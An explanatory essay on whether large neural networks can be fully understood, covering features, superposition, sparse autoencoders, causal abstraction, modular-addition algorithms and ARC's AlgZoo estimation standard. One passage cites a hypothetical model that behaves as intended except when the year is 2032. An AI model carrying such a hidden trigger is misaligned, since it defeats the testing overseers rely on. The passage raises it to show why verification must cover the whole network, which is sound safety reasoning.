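# Can large neural networks be fully understood, or only described by what they do?

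## What can be seen inside a neural network, and why it is not yet an explanation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a very large number of additions and multiplications. The result depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. An automatic procedure called training sets them, rather than a programmer. Today's chatbots are networks of this kind, and anyone who has a network's file of weights can look at every number in it. In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model online, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Reading one per second would take almost 89,000 years, and the reader still could not say why the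 model answers a question the way it does.

Some researchers think that a complete account of how a large network's parts produce its behaviour is possible and worth pursuing. Others think the realistic goal is to describe what the network and its parts do, without explaining how every component brings it about.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It begins by looking up a long list of numbers for each token in the text, called the token's embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to those numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the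 layers so far. In large models the list can be tens of thousands of numbers long. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 93 layers, according to its model card.

A typical layer has an attention part and a part made of neurons. Each head in the attention part scores the current token and the earlier ones for relevance, then copies information from those with high scores into the current token's residual stream. In models with at least two layers of attention, Elhage and colleagues found heads that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These heads, which they named induction heads, let a model complete an unusual name the second time it appears.

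A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a simple function. The simplest in common use is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, a single number, is the neuron's activation. (Researchers also use "activations" for all the intermediate numbers in a network.) The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

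A computer can print any of these numbers at any point, but some of them mean nothing on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all the matrices that interact with the residual stream would change the numbers in the file without changing how the model behaves.

A trained network's weights come with no notes explaining them. Training starts from more or less random weights, measures how wrong the model's predictions are (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this on enormous amounts of text. Olah, one of the founders of the field, compares this with ordinary software in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers write a design document and then source code, which a compiler turns into a binary file. Training goes straight from the objective to the weights, and "there was never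 anything like source code in the middle". As Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, researchers know the full wiring and every learned value, but what those values encode remains opaque.

### A network of three neurons

One might suspect that sheer size is the whole trouble. A network small enough to work through by hand suggests otherwise. It takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has three neurons:

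- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b)
- h₃ = ReLU(−b)
- output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | −6 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In each row, the output is the larger of the two inputs. Anyone who can subtract can check these rows and work out a thousand more. They would then strongly suspect that the network computes the maximum, but they might still not know why it does, or whether the next row will be an exception.

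h₂ − h₃ always equals *b*, because one of the two neurons is zero, the other gives the size of *b*, and the subtraction gives it the right sign. h₁ is the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*, or zero if it doesn't. The network therefore starts with *b* and adds enough to reach *a* whenever *a* is larger. This explanation covers every pair of numbers and also lets us predict the effect of changing the weights. For example, doubling the contribution of h₁ would make the output too large whenever *a* is larger than *b*.

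The explanation groups the parts and describes what each group does, using only numbers that were already visible. For example, h₂ and h₃ belong together, which can't be seen from either one alone. A patient reader can find the grouping among three neurons in a few minutes. With billions of weights, nobody knows beforehand what the groups are, and most of the terms in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for them, are proposals about what to look for.

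### Features and circuits

The proposals go back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The researchers spent thousands of hours examining single neurons, mostly in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, to floppy ears and to wheels. They use "feature" to mean a property like these that the network represents internally. The property may be of the input or of some stage of the computation, and it may correspond to one neuron or to a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of neurons.

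Olah concedes in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that the definition of a feature is shakier than it sounds. If a feature must be something a person can name, the definition excludes anything people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be decomposed. This is more satisfying, but it works only if the representation does decompose that way, which is a large part of what researchers disagree about.

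A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and its incoming weights are strongly positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. Weights that looked like noise make sense once you know what they connect. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own account of how the original worked, and the replacement largely reproduced the original's behaviour. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible story about a neuron, although they also report many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

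Some neurons, called polysemantic, are hard to interpret because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-page requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider them separately.

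### Superposition

Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a dedicated car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly respond to dogs in the next. They called this superposition. The superposition hypothesis, as researchers now use the term, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

Geometry makes this possible. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features and has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

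- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The scheme stores the features that are present by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the two products, and applying ReLU. With only feature 1 present, the stored pair is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. With features 1 and 2 both present, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are recovered at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel, the stored pair is (0, 0), and no feature can be recovered. The scheme therefore works well if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and they seldom occur together. Someone who inspected only the first stored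 number would call it polysemantic, because it is 1 for one feature and −0.5 for either of the other two.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training produces such arrangements by itself. Their networks compute ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where *x* lists the features present, the columns of *W* are the directions and *b* is an adjustable offset (zero in the example above). They made up the data, so they knew what the features were. A network with 20 features and five hidden numbers kept only the five most important features when all 20 were usually present. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other shapes. Without the ReLU, it never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far these results carry over to real networks, and Cammarata, in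 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, has since disputed that superposition explains the early evidence at all.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. The model must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict that token with certainty, but in the other situations it can only split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron acquires two unrelated meanings.

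### Tools for looking and for interfering

If features do overlap, researchers can try to separate them. Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. For each token, the autoencoder converts the 512 activations into 4,096 numbers, one per candidate feature (other runs had as many as 131,072). Each candidate has a fixed direction, and the autoencoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its number, to rebuild the original activations. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and total feature activity, and the second penalty pushes most of the 4,096 numbers to zero on any given token. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is active and give it a label.

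This procedure ignores how the language model later uses its activations. The dictionary could therefore be just a convenient way to redescribe them, and its entries may not be the units in which the model computes. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether they are, and separately checked the features by their effects on the model's output.

The most direct way to check is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network and seeing what changes. In the three-neuron network, setting h₃ to zero leaves every answer correct when *b* is zero or more, but makes every answer wrong when *b* is negative. An experimenter who tried only positive numbers would conclude that h₃ does nothing, and the same mistake is possible in a network of any size. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran a large ablation on an open language model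 that uses only selected blocks of its neurons for each token. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks and zeroed the others, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent, according to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. This shows how few neurons the model needs on a typical token, but not what those neurons do.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, place probes among the top-down methods because the researcher picks a concept first and then searches for it. A probe on h₃ could detect with perfect accuracy whether *b* is negative. But the sign of *b* does not determine which input is larger, and the network uses h₃ only to help rebuild *b*. A successful probe shows that the information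 is present, but researchers need a different test to learn whether the network uses it, and for what.

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. A steering vector is a direction that they add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour. One way to get such a direction is by subtraction. For example, the embedding of "woman" minus the embedding of "man" gives roughly a direction for gender. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more polite, then the direction has a causal effect on politeness, but researchers can use that effect without knowing what the later layers do with the vector.

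### How whole networks became the target

Early looks inside networks were discouraging. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recalls a 2013 study of vision models in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and *Zoom In*, which came out of that work at OpenAI, expressed the hope that testable claims about small circuits would eventually add up to claims about a whole model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remembers that for decades the conventional wisdom held this to be impossible. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, applied the approach to language models and compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They worked only on attention-only models of at most two layers, and said that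 full reverse engineering of large models was a very long way off. In June 2022 Olah gave a reason to think it could be done. Nobody can check what a network does on every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size, but the parameters are a finite description of the same behaviour. Olah granted that there may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often manage to understand them eventually. In 2024 Bereska and Gavves defined the field by its ambition to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps "in a format as explicit as pseudocode". Researchers in the field have been openly split over that ambition since late 2025.

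## Mechanistic, functional and behavioural descriptions told apart

Much of the disagreement over whether large neural networks can be fully understood is about what kind of description would count as full understanding. A behavioural description covers how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, based only on observation and tests. A functional description covers what a system or one of its parts does, without specifying how every component brings that about. A mechanistic explanation covers how the internal parts and their interactions cause the output.

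### One sum, described three ways

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three mid-sized language models all 10,000 sums *a* + *b* with *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 percent right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent. A complete table of the models' answers would be a behavioural description, and anyone who can type sums into the models could make one.

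"GPT-J adds two-digit numbers" is a functional description of the whole model. It goes beyond the table because it treats one answer in five as a mistake. GPT-J's parts have functional descriptions too. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position in the text. Restoring 20 of the 448 heads had 84 percent of the effect of restoring them all. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine the numbers, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn the result into scores for the possible answers. We can use these descriptions to decide where to intervene in the model, but they don't explain how the neurons combine the numbers.

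Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a mechanism for addition in which the residual stream encodes a number *a* as a mixture of nine quantities: *a* itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair works like a dial that goes round once every T numbers. The number 37 puts the T = 10 dial at 7 and the T = 100 dial at 37. Adding 45 moves the T = 10 dial forward by 5, past 0 to 2, and the T = 100 dial forward by 45, to 82. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found this procedure, now known as the Clock algorithm, in a one-layer network.

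Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activations at that number with those the nine-part formula gives for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations and 6.13 when they used a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size. The formula captures most of what GPT-J uses, but they tested it only on sums the model gets right, not on its mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that such models instead rely on a collection of heuristics in particular neurons, with no single algorithm. We can't tell from the table of answers which account is right.

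The same sentence can belong to two kinds of description. For example, "Layers 14 to 18 combine the numbers" is part of a mechanistic explanation of GPT-J, but only a functional description of layers 14 to 18.

### Marr's levels and Dennett's stance

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. Researchers already have an essentially complete formal description of the implementation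 level, which consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. They don't know the algorithm, and they often lack a precise statement of what the network is computing.

A behavioural description falls short of even the computational level because it does not determine which function the network computes. A table of correct sums up to 99 + 99 fits addition, but it also fits any rule that matches addition over that range and differs from it for larger numbers.

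The levels of description are distinct because one function can have many mechanisms. A child with a pencil, a mechanical adding machine and GPT-J can all add, but the child carries tens, while GPT-J apparently represents numbers as rotations and combines them, like turning a dial. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and functionalists about consciousness rely on it when they argue that a machine could have experiences. It means that a functional description stays true when the parts change, but also that nobody can deduce the mechanism from the function.

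We can predict a system well without knowing its mechanism. One way is to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player can predict that a program will capture an undefended queen without knowing how the program searches for moves. If we assume that Llama3.1-8B knows how to add and wants to answer correctly, we will correctly predict its answers to 98 percent of the sums. The same assumption about GPT-J leads to wrong predictions for almost one sum in five, and we can't use it to tell which sums those will be.

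Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places Dennett in a tradition of interpreting minds from behaviour, which has gradually fallen out of favour. Chalmers wants to keep describing networks in terms of beliefs and goals, but to use evidence from inside the network. He models this on a problem David Lewis posed in 1974, which is to work out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Although nobody has all the physical facts about a person, researchers can get nearly all the computational facts about a network.

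Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a war has begun or having the goal that one begins. A list of active concepts is not enough for this, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. The long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's goals, judgments and degrees of confidence. Chalmers allows a thin sense of "goal" and "belief", in which even a thermostat has a goal, to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds.

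Current methods produce only parts of such a log. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When the researchers changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network's moves changed accordingly. But each proposition needed its own probe, and training a probe requires examples already labelled true or false. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but they don't show how those concepts combine into propositions, and it is unclear whether either method can find goals. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*.

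A thought log would be a functional description based on mechanistic evidence. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but thinks it can be too hard for people to follow and can miss reasons and generalisations.

### When a high-level description is true of a network

Anyone can attribute a goal or an algorithm to a network, so we need a way to test whether the attribution is wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides such a test. It is easiest to follow on the three-neuron network that finds the larger of two numbers, where h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b), h₃ = ReLU(−b) and the output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

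1. Write the description as a small program with named variables. Here, B is *b*, E is the amount by which *a* exceeds *b* (or zero), and the output is B + E.
2. Match each variable with some neurons, and state how to read its value from them. B corresponds to h₂ − h₃, and E to h₁.
3. Run the network on one input, but overwrite the neurons for one variable with the values they take on another input. With (7, 2) as the input and B's neurons taken from (3, 5), h₁ is 5, h₂ is 5 and h₃ is 0, so the output is 10.
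4. Make the same swap in the program. E is 5 and B is 5, so the output is again 10.

Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same output after every interchange intervention.

Another program first decides whether *a* is greater than *b*, then outputs *a* if it is and *b* if it isn't. It also gives the right answer for every input. Its decision most naturally matches h₁, which is positive exactly when *a* is greater. When the network runs on (3, 5) with h₁ taken from (7, 2), it outputs 5 + 5 − 0 = 10. The program outputs 3 when it runs on (3, 5) with its decision switched to "*a* is greater". Under this matching, the program is therefore a false description of the network, although no list of inputs and outputs could have shown this.

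Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand to judge whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Their program describing it passed all of the more than half a million swaps they defined. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the program. They first had to find a rotation of its activations that separated the program's variables.

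Large models do not match simple programs perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate causal abstraction as the realistic aim for them. One measure is the proportion of swaps after which the program and the network agree. The result depends on which swaps the researchers try and how close a match they require, and Geiger and colleagues accept that the right standard will vary with the use. Calling a program "true of the network" therefore means that it is true to some degree, over some range of inputs.

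In this framework, a behavioural description is a program with an input, an output and no intermediate values to swap. LIME, a tool that fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs near a given input, works at this level. It gives the same explanation for any two models that behave the same way, even if their internals differ.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, meaning it explains the network and not the product built around it. If a chatbot sends its sums to a calculator, an explanation of the network can cover why the network called the calculator but not how the calculator added. It must be ontic, so the parts it names have to exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. This excludes correlations, general laws and explanations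 by purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood. Finally, it must be falsifiable, as the program that compares *a* and *b* was.

By this standard, a functional description alone is not mechanistic interpretability. An explanation must reproduce the network's answers, and its intermediate steps must also match the network's activations layer by layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that how precise the match should be depends on the explanation's purpose. They also say that the field depends on a conjecture they do not argue for, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which in its weak form holds that humans can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such systems.

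### Finding functions by looking for mechanisms

The line between function and mechanism is less sharp in practice. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, start from society's need to anticipate how an AI system will behave in untested situations. That requires knowing the system's functional organisation, meaning which parts do what and how they work together. Since training produced this organisation, researchers have to discover it as biologists would, by dividing an ability into sub-functions, locating each one in some part of the system, and checking the result by experiment or by rebuilding the part. Kästner and Crook argue that tools like LIME, which explain one decision at a time, will not reveal this organisation, even if researchers combine many of them.

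One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not suggested this would happen, and pointing out that the label influenced the answer does not explain why it did. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases.

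This is good evidence that looking inside a network can yield functional descriptions that testing misses, but weaker evidence that those descriptions need a full mechanism. A researcher could arrive at the functional description "This neuron responds to phones and to the word *phone*" by showing CLIP many images and recording the neuron, without tracing any weights. Kästner and Crook ask only for as much explanation as the purpose requires. They answer the objection that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters by saying that researchers look for recurring patterns and need not explain a model "all the way down".

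### Explaining the recipe instead

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) proposes explaining a network by its architecture, training data, loss and learning rule, at least for now, rather than by its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand this code, but nobody understands the millions of weights that training produces.

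Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding seems to need a compact description, and that some skills may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out most of the skill. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to describe compactly, because so much of the knowledge is arbitrary. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no principle implies either fact. Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. That works because atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique.

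The argument is stronger against a compact list of what a network knows than against a compact account of how it works. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, the dials in GPT-J compute thousands of sums without storing a list of them. An account of how a model stores and retrieves facts might likewise be short, even if the facts are too numerous to list briefly. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

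Explaining the recipe has another difficulty, which is that very similar recipes can produce different mechanisms.

### Two networks with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59, where 0 follows 58 much as 1 follows 12 on a clock. One network had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which could not favour one number over the other. Both learned to place the numbers around circles.

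The network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm and added the two angles. The other one took the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and worked out the answer from the midpoint's direction. Zhong and colleagues named this method Pizza, because the regions belonging to the possible answers look like slices. For a candidate answer *c* on one circle, the two methods give these scores, where *w* is 2π/59 times a whole number that differs between circles:

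- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the correct answer. The extra factor in Pizza is at most 1 and multiplies all the scores for a pair equally. It is never zero, because 59 is odd and so no two numbers are exactly opposite each other. The two methods therefore agree on all 3,481 pairs in exact arithmetic.

Pizza is less robust than Clock. On the circle where *w* is 2π/59, the correct answer to 0 + 29 scores 1 with Clock and only 0.027 with Pizza. Pizza scores low because 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The trained Pizza network compensates by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall, and to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*. The Clock network's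 accuracy did not depend on the difference.

| Question about the two networks | Description that answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is 20 + 45? | Behavioural | 6, for both |
| What do they do? | Functional | Both add modulo 59 |
| Which sums fail first if circles are lost? | Mechanistic | In the Pizza network, those whose numbers are nearly opposite on the circles that remain |
| Why do they differ? | Training recipe, together with the mechanisms | Clock needs multiplication, which ordinary attention can supply; Pizza can do without it |

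A behavioural description that included the scores as well as the answers would distinguish the two networks. Zhong and colleagues used the scores as evidence. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. But they needed both formulas to make the comparison. The training recipe explains the difference only once somebody has found it, because a reader could not have learned from the two training programs that there were two algorithms.

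Whether the networks compute differently depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together identify it. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, and the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

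Their description covers far more networks than either formula does, and it explains why a network needs several circles. But it leaves out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. An engineer who wanted to shrink the Pizza network by removing a circle would need that factor to know which sums the network might then get wrong.

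## What full understanding would mean, tested on very small networks

Researchers who want to understand networks fully have not agreed on how good an explanation would need to be. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal but concedes that it has no watertight definition. Gao thinks researchers can measure progress without one because existing methods are still far from full understanding. All of them score exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao and others can think of.

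### How much a person would have to know

In a long reply to Gao's post, one reader asked what the goal was supposed to be and objected to each answer Gao might give.

In the most demanding sense, full understanding means that one person understands the whole network and can answer any question about it without handing the question to another system. The commenter considers this unattainable because the world is very detailed, a model that learns from it takes on much of that detail, and one person can't hold it all. Anyone who has worked through the three-neuron network that finds a maximum meets this standard, so the objection is about size. For a large model, a short account of how it stores facts would not be enough, because answering every question also requires knowing the facts.

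Suppose instead that the person can take as long as necessary and study only the parts that bear on a given question. The commenter replies that to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires the whole network. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032. If it isn't, the model behaves exactly as its developers want, and if it is, the model does something completely different. Somebody who studied only the parts that carry out ordinary requests would conclude that the model is safe. One person doesn't have to hold everything in mind, since a team or a program could check the network piece by piece, but the check has to cover the whole network.

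The last fallback is to give up certainty and accept heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof but make an answer much more reliable than testing alone would. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this approach, but two findings are discouraging. In self-repair, later parts of a model compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier part. Some attention heads, called negative heads, suppress the answer that other heads promote. In both cases, what a part contributes depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The commenter also doubts that research with this goal should still be called "ambitious", since pragmatic interpretability accepts partial understanding too. Still, the commenter likes most of the research Gao describes and wants it to continue.

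How much more reliable a heuristic argument makes an answer is something researchers can measure, at least for small networks.

### Explaining a network by predicting how well it does

*AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Researchers have fully explained only the very smallest. The center offers the networks as a test for anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. Its proposed standard treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning a prediction deduced from the network's structure. If a network has to choose between ten numbers, predicting that it will be right 10 percent of the time is already a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. A better explanation should give a better estimate.

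People usually measure how often a network is right by running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts this with mechanistic estimation. In its example, a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits in each input and 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs. It counts only the hundred inputs checked and does not extend the pattern to the others without a reason. The center believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why. The estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

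A mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, and sampling is hard to beat. The average squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples. For a network that is right 95.3 percent of the time, 10,000 random inputs typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. If the network has a few hundred parameters, a laptop can run them in less than a second.

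The center conjectures that this is always possible, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every kind of network should have an estimator, and every setting of the weights an explanation, so that the estimator using that explanation does at least as well as sampling on any computing budget. If the budget is enough for N runs, the estimator's squared error can be at most the variance divided by N. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights, but it could still simply state the accuracy. To close this loophole, the center gives the network an extra input that changes the question, and requires good estimates on average over random choices of that input. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. The standard also leaves out the person Gao's critic began with, since nobody has to be able to read the explanation.

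Knowing a network's structure can make it much easier to estimate the chance of a rare failure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, and estimating it by random sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their chances separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

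Some facts about a network may have no explanation. *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. By chance, the circuit outputs 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits. The estimator can ignore the other 90 bits, but nothing explains the 49 percent, so it has to run all 1,024 cases. The Alignment Research Center therefore doesn't expect understanding to beat sampling by much in every case, but it does expect large gains in trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

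### A network with ten weights

The *AlgZoo* networks that the center has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These recurrent networks read one number at a time and carry a short list of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The smallest has two neurons and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to find the position of the smaller one.

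Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing about the network's behaviour. The researchers used this freedom to make the two input weights exactly +1 and −1. After the first number, the activations are then

- u = ReLU(x₀)
- v = ReLU(−x₀)

and after the second number they are

- p = ReLU(x₁ − αu + βv)
- q = ReLU(−x₁ + γu − δv)

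In the trained network, α and δ are between 0 and 1, while β and γ are at least 1. The network scores each position and picks the one with the higher score. The second position's score minus the first's is D = mq − kp, where the positive numbers m and k combine the four output weights. D should be negative when x₀ is smaller and positive when x₁ is smaller.

If α, β, γ and δ were all exactly 1, *p* would be ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and *q* would be ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the pair 3 and 5, *p* would be 2 and *q* would be 0, so D would be negative and the network would correctly pick the first position. The researchers built such a network by hand, and it is always right. In the trained network the four numbers only come near to this arrangement, and there are six cases, depending on the sign of x₀ and on which neurons are active at the end:

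| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above γx₀ | p | k(αx₀ − x₁) |
| positive | between αx₀ and γx₀ | p and q | (kα + mγ)x₀ − (k + m)x₁ |
| positive | below αx₀ | q | m(γx₀ − x₁) |
| negative | above δx₀ | p | k(βx₀ − x₁) |
| negative | between βx₀ and δx₀ | p and q | (kβ + mδ)x₀ − (k + m)x₁ |
| negative | below βx₀ | q | m(δx₀ − x₁) |

When only one neuron is active, D always has the right sign. In the top row, for example, x₁ is larger than γx₀ and therefore larger than both x₀ and αx₀, so D is correctly negative.

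The network can go wrong only in the two regions where both neurons are active. There, D has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, and the network is perfect only if a₀ equals a₁. Training brought them to within about one part in 2,048 of each other. If a₀ is larger by that amount, the network incorrectly ranks 1 above 1.0002 when 1 comes first.

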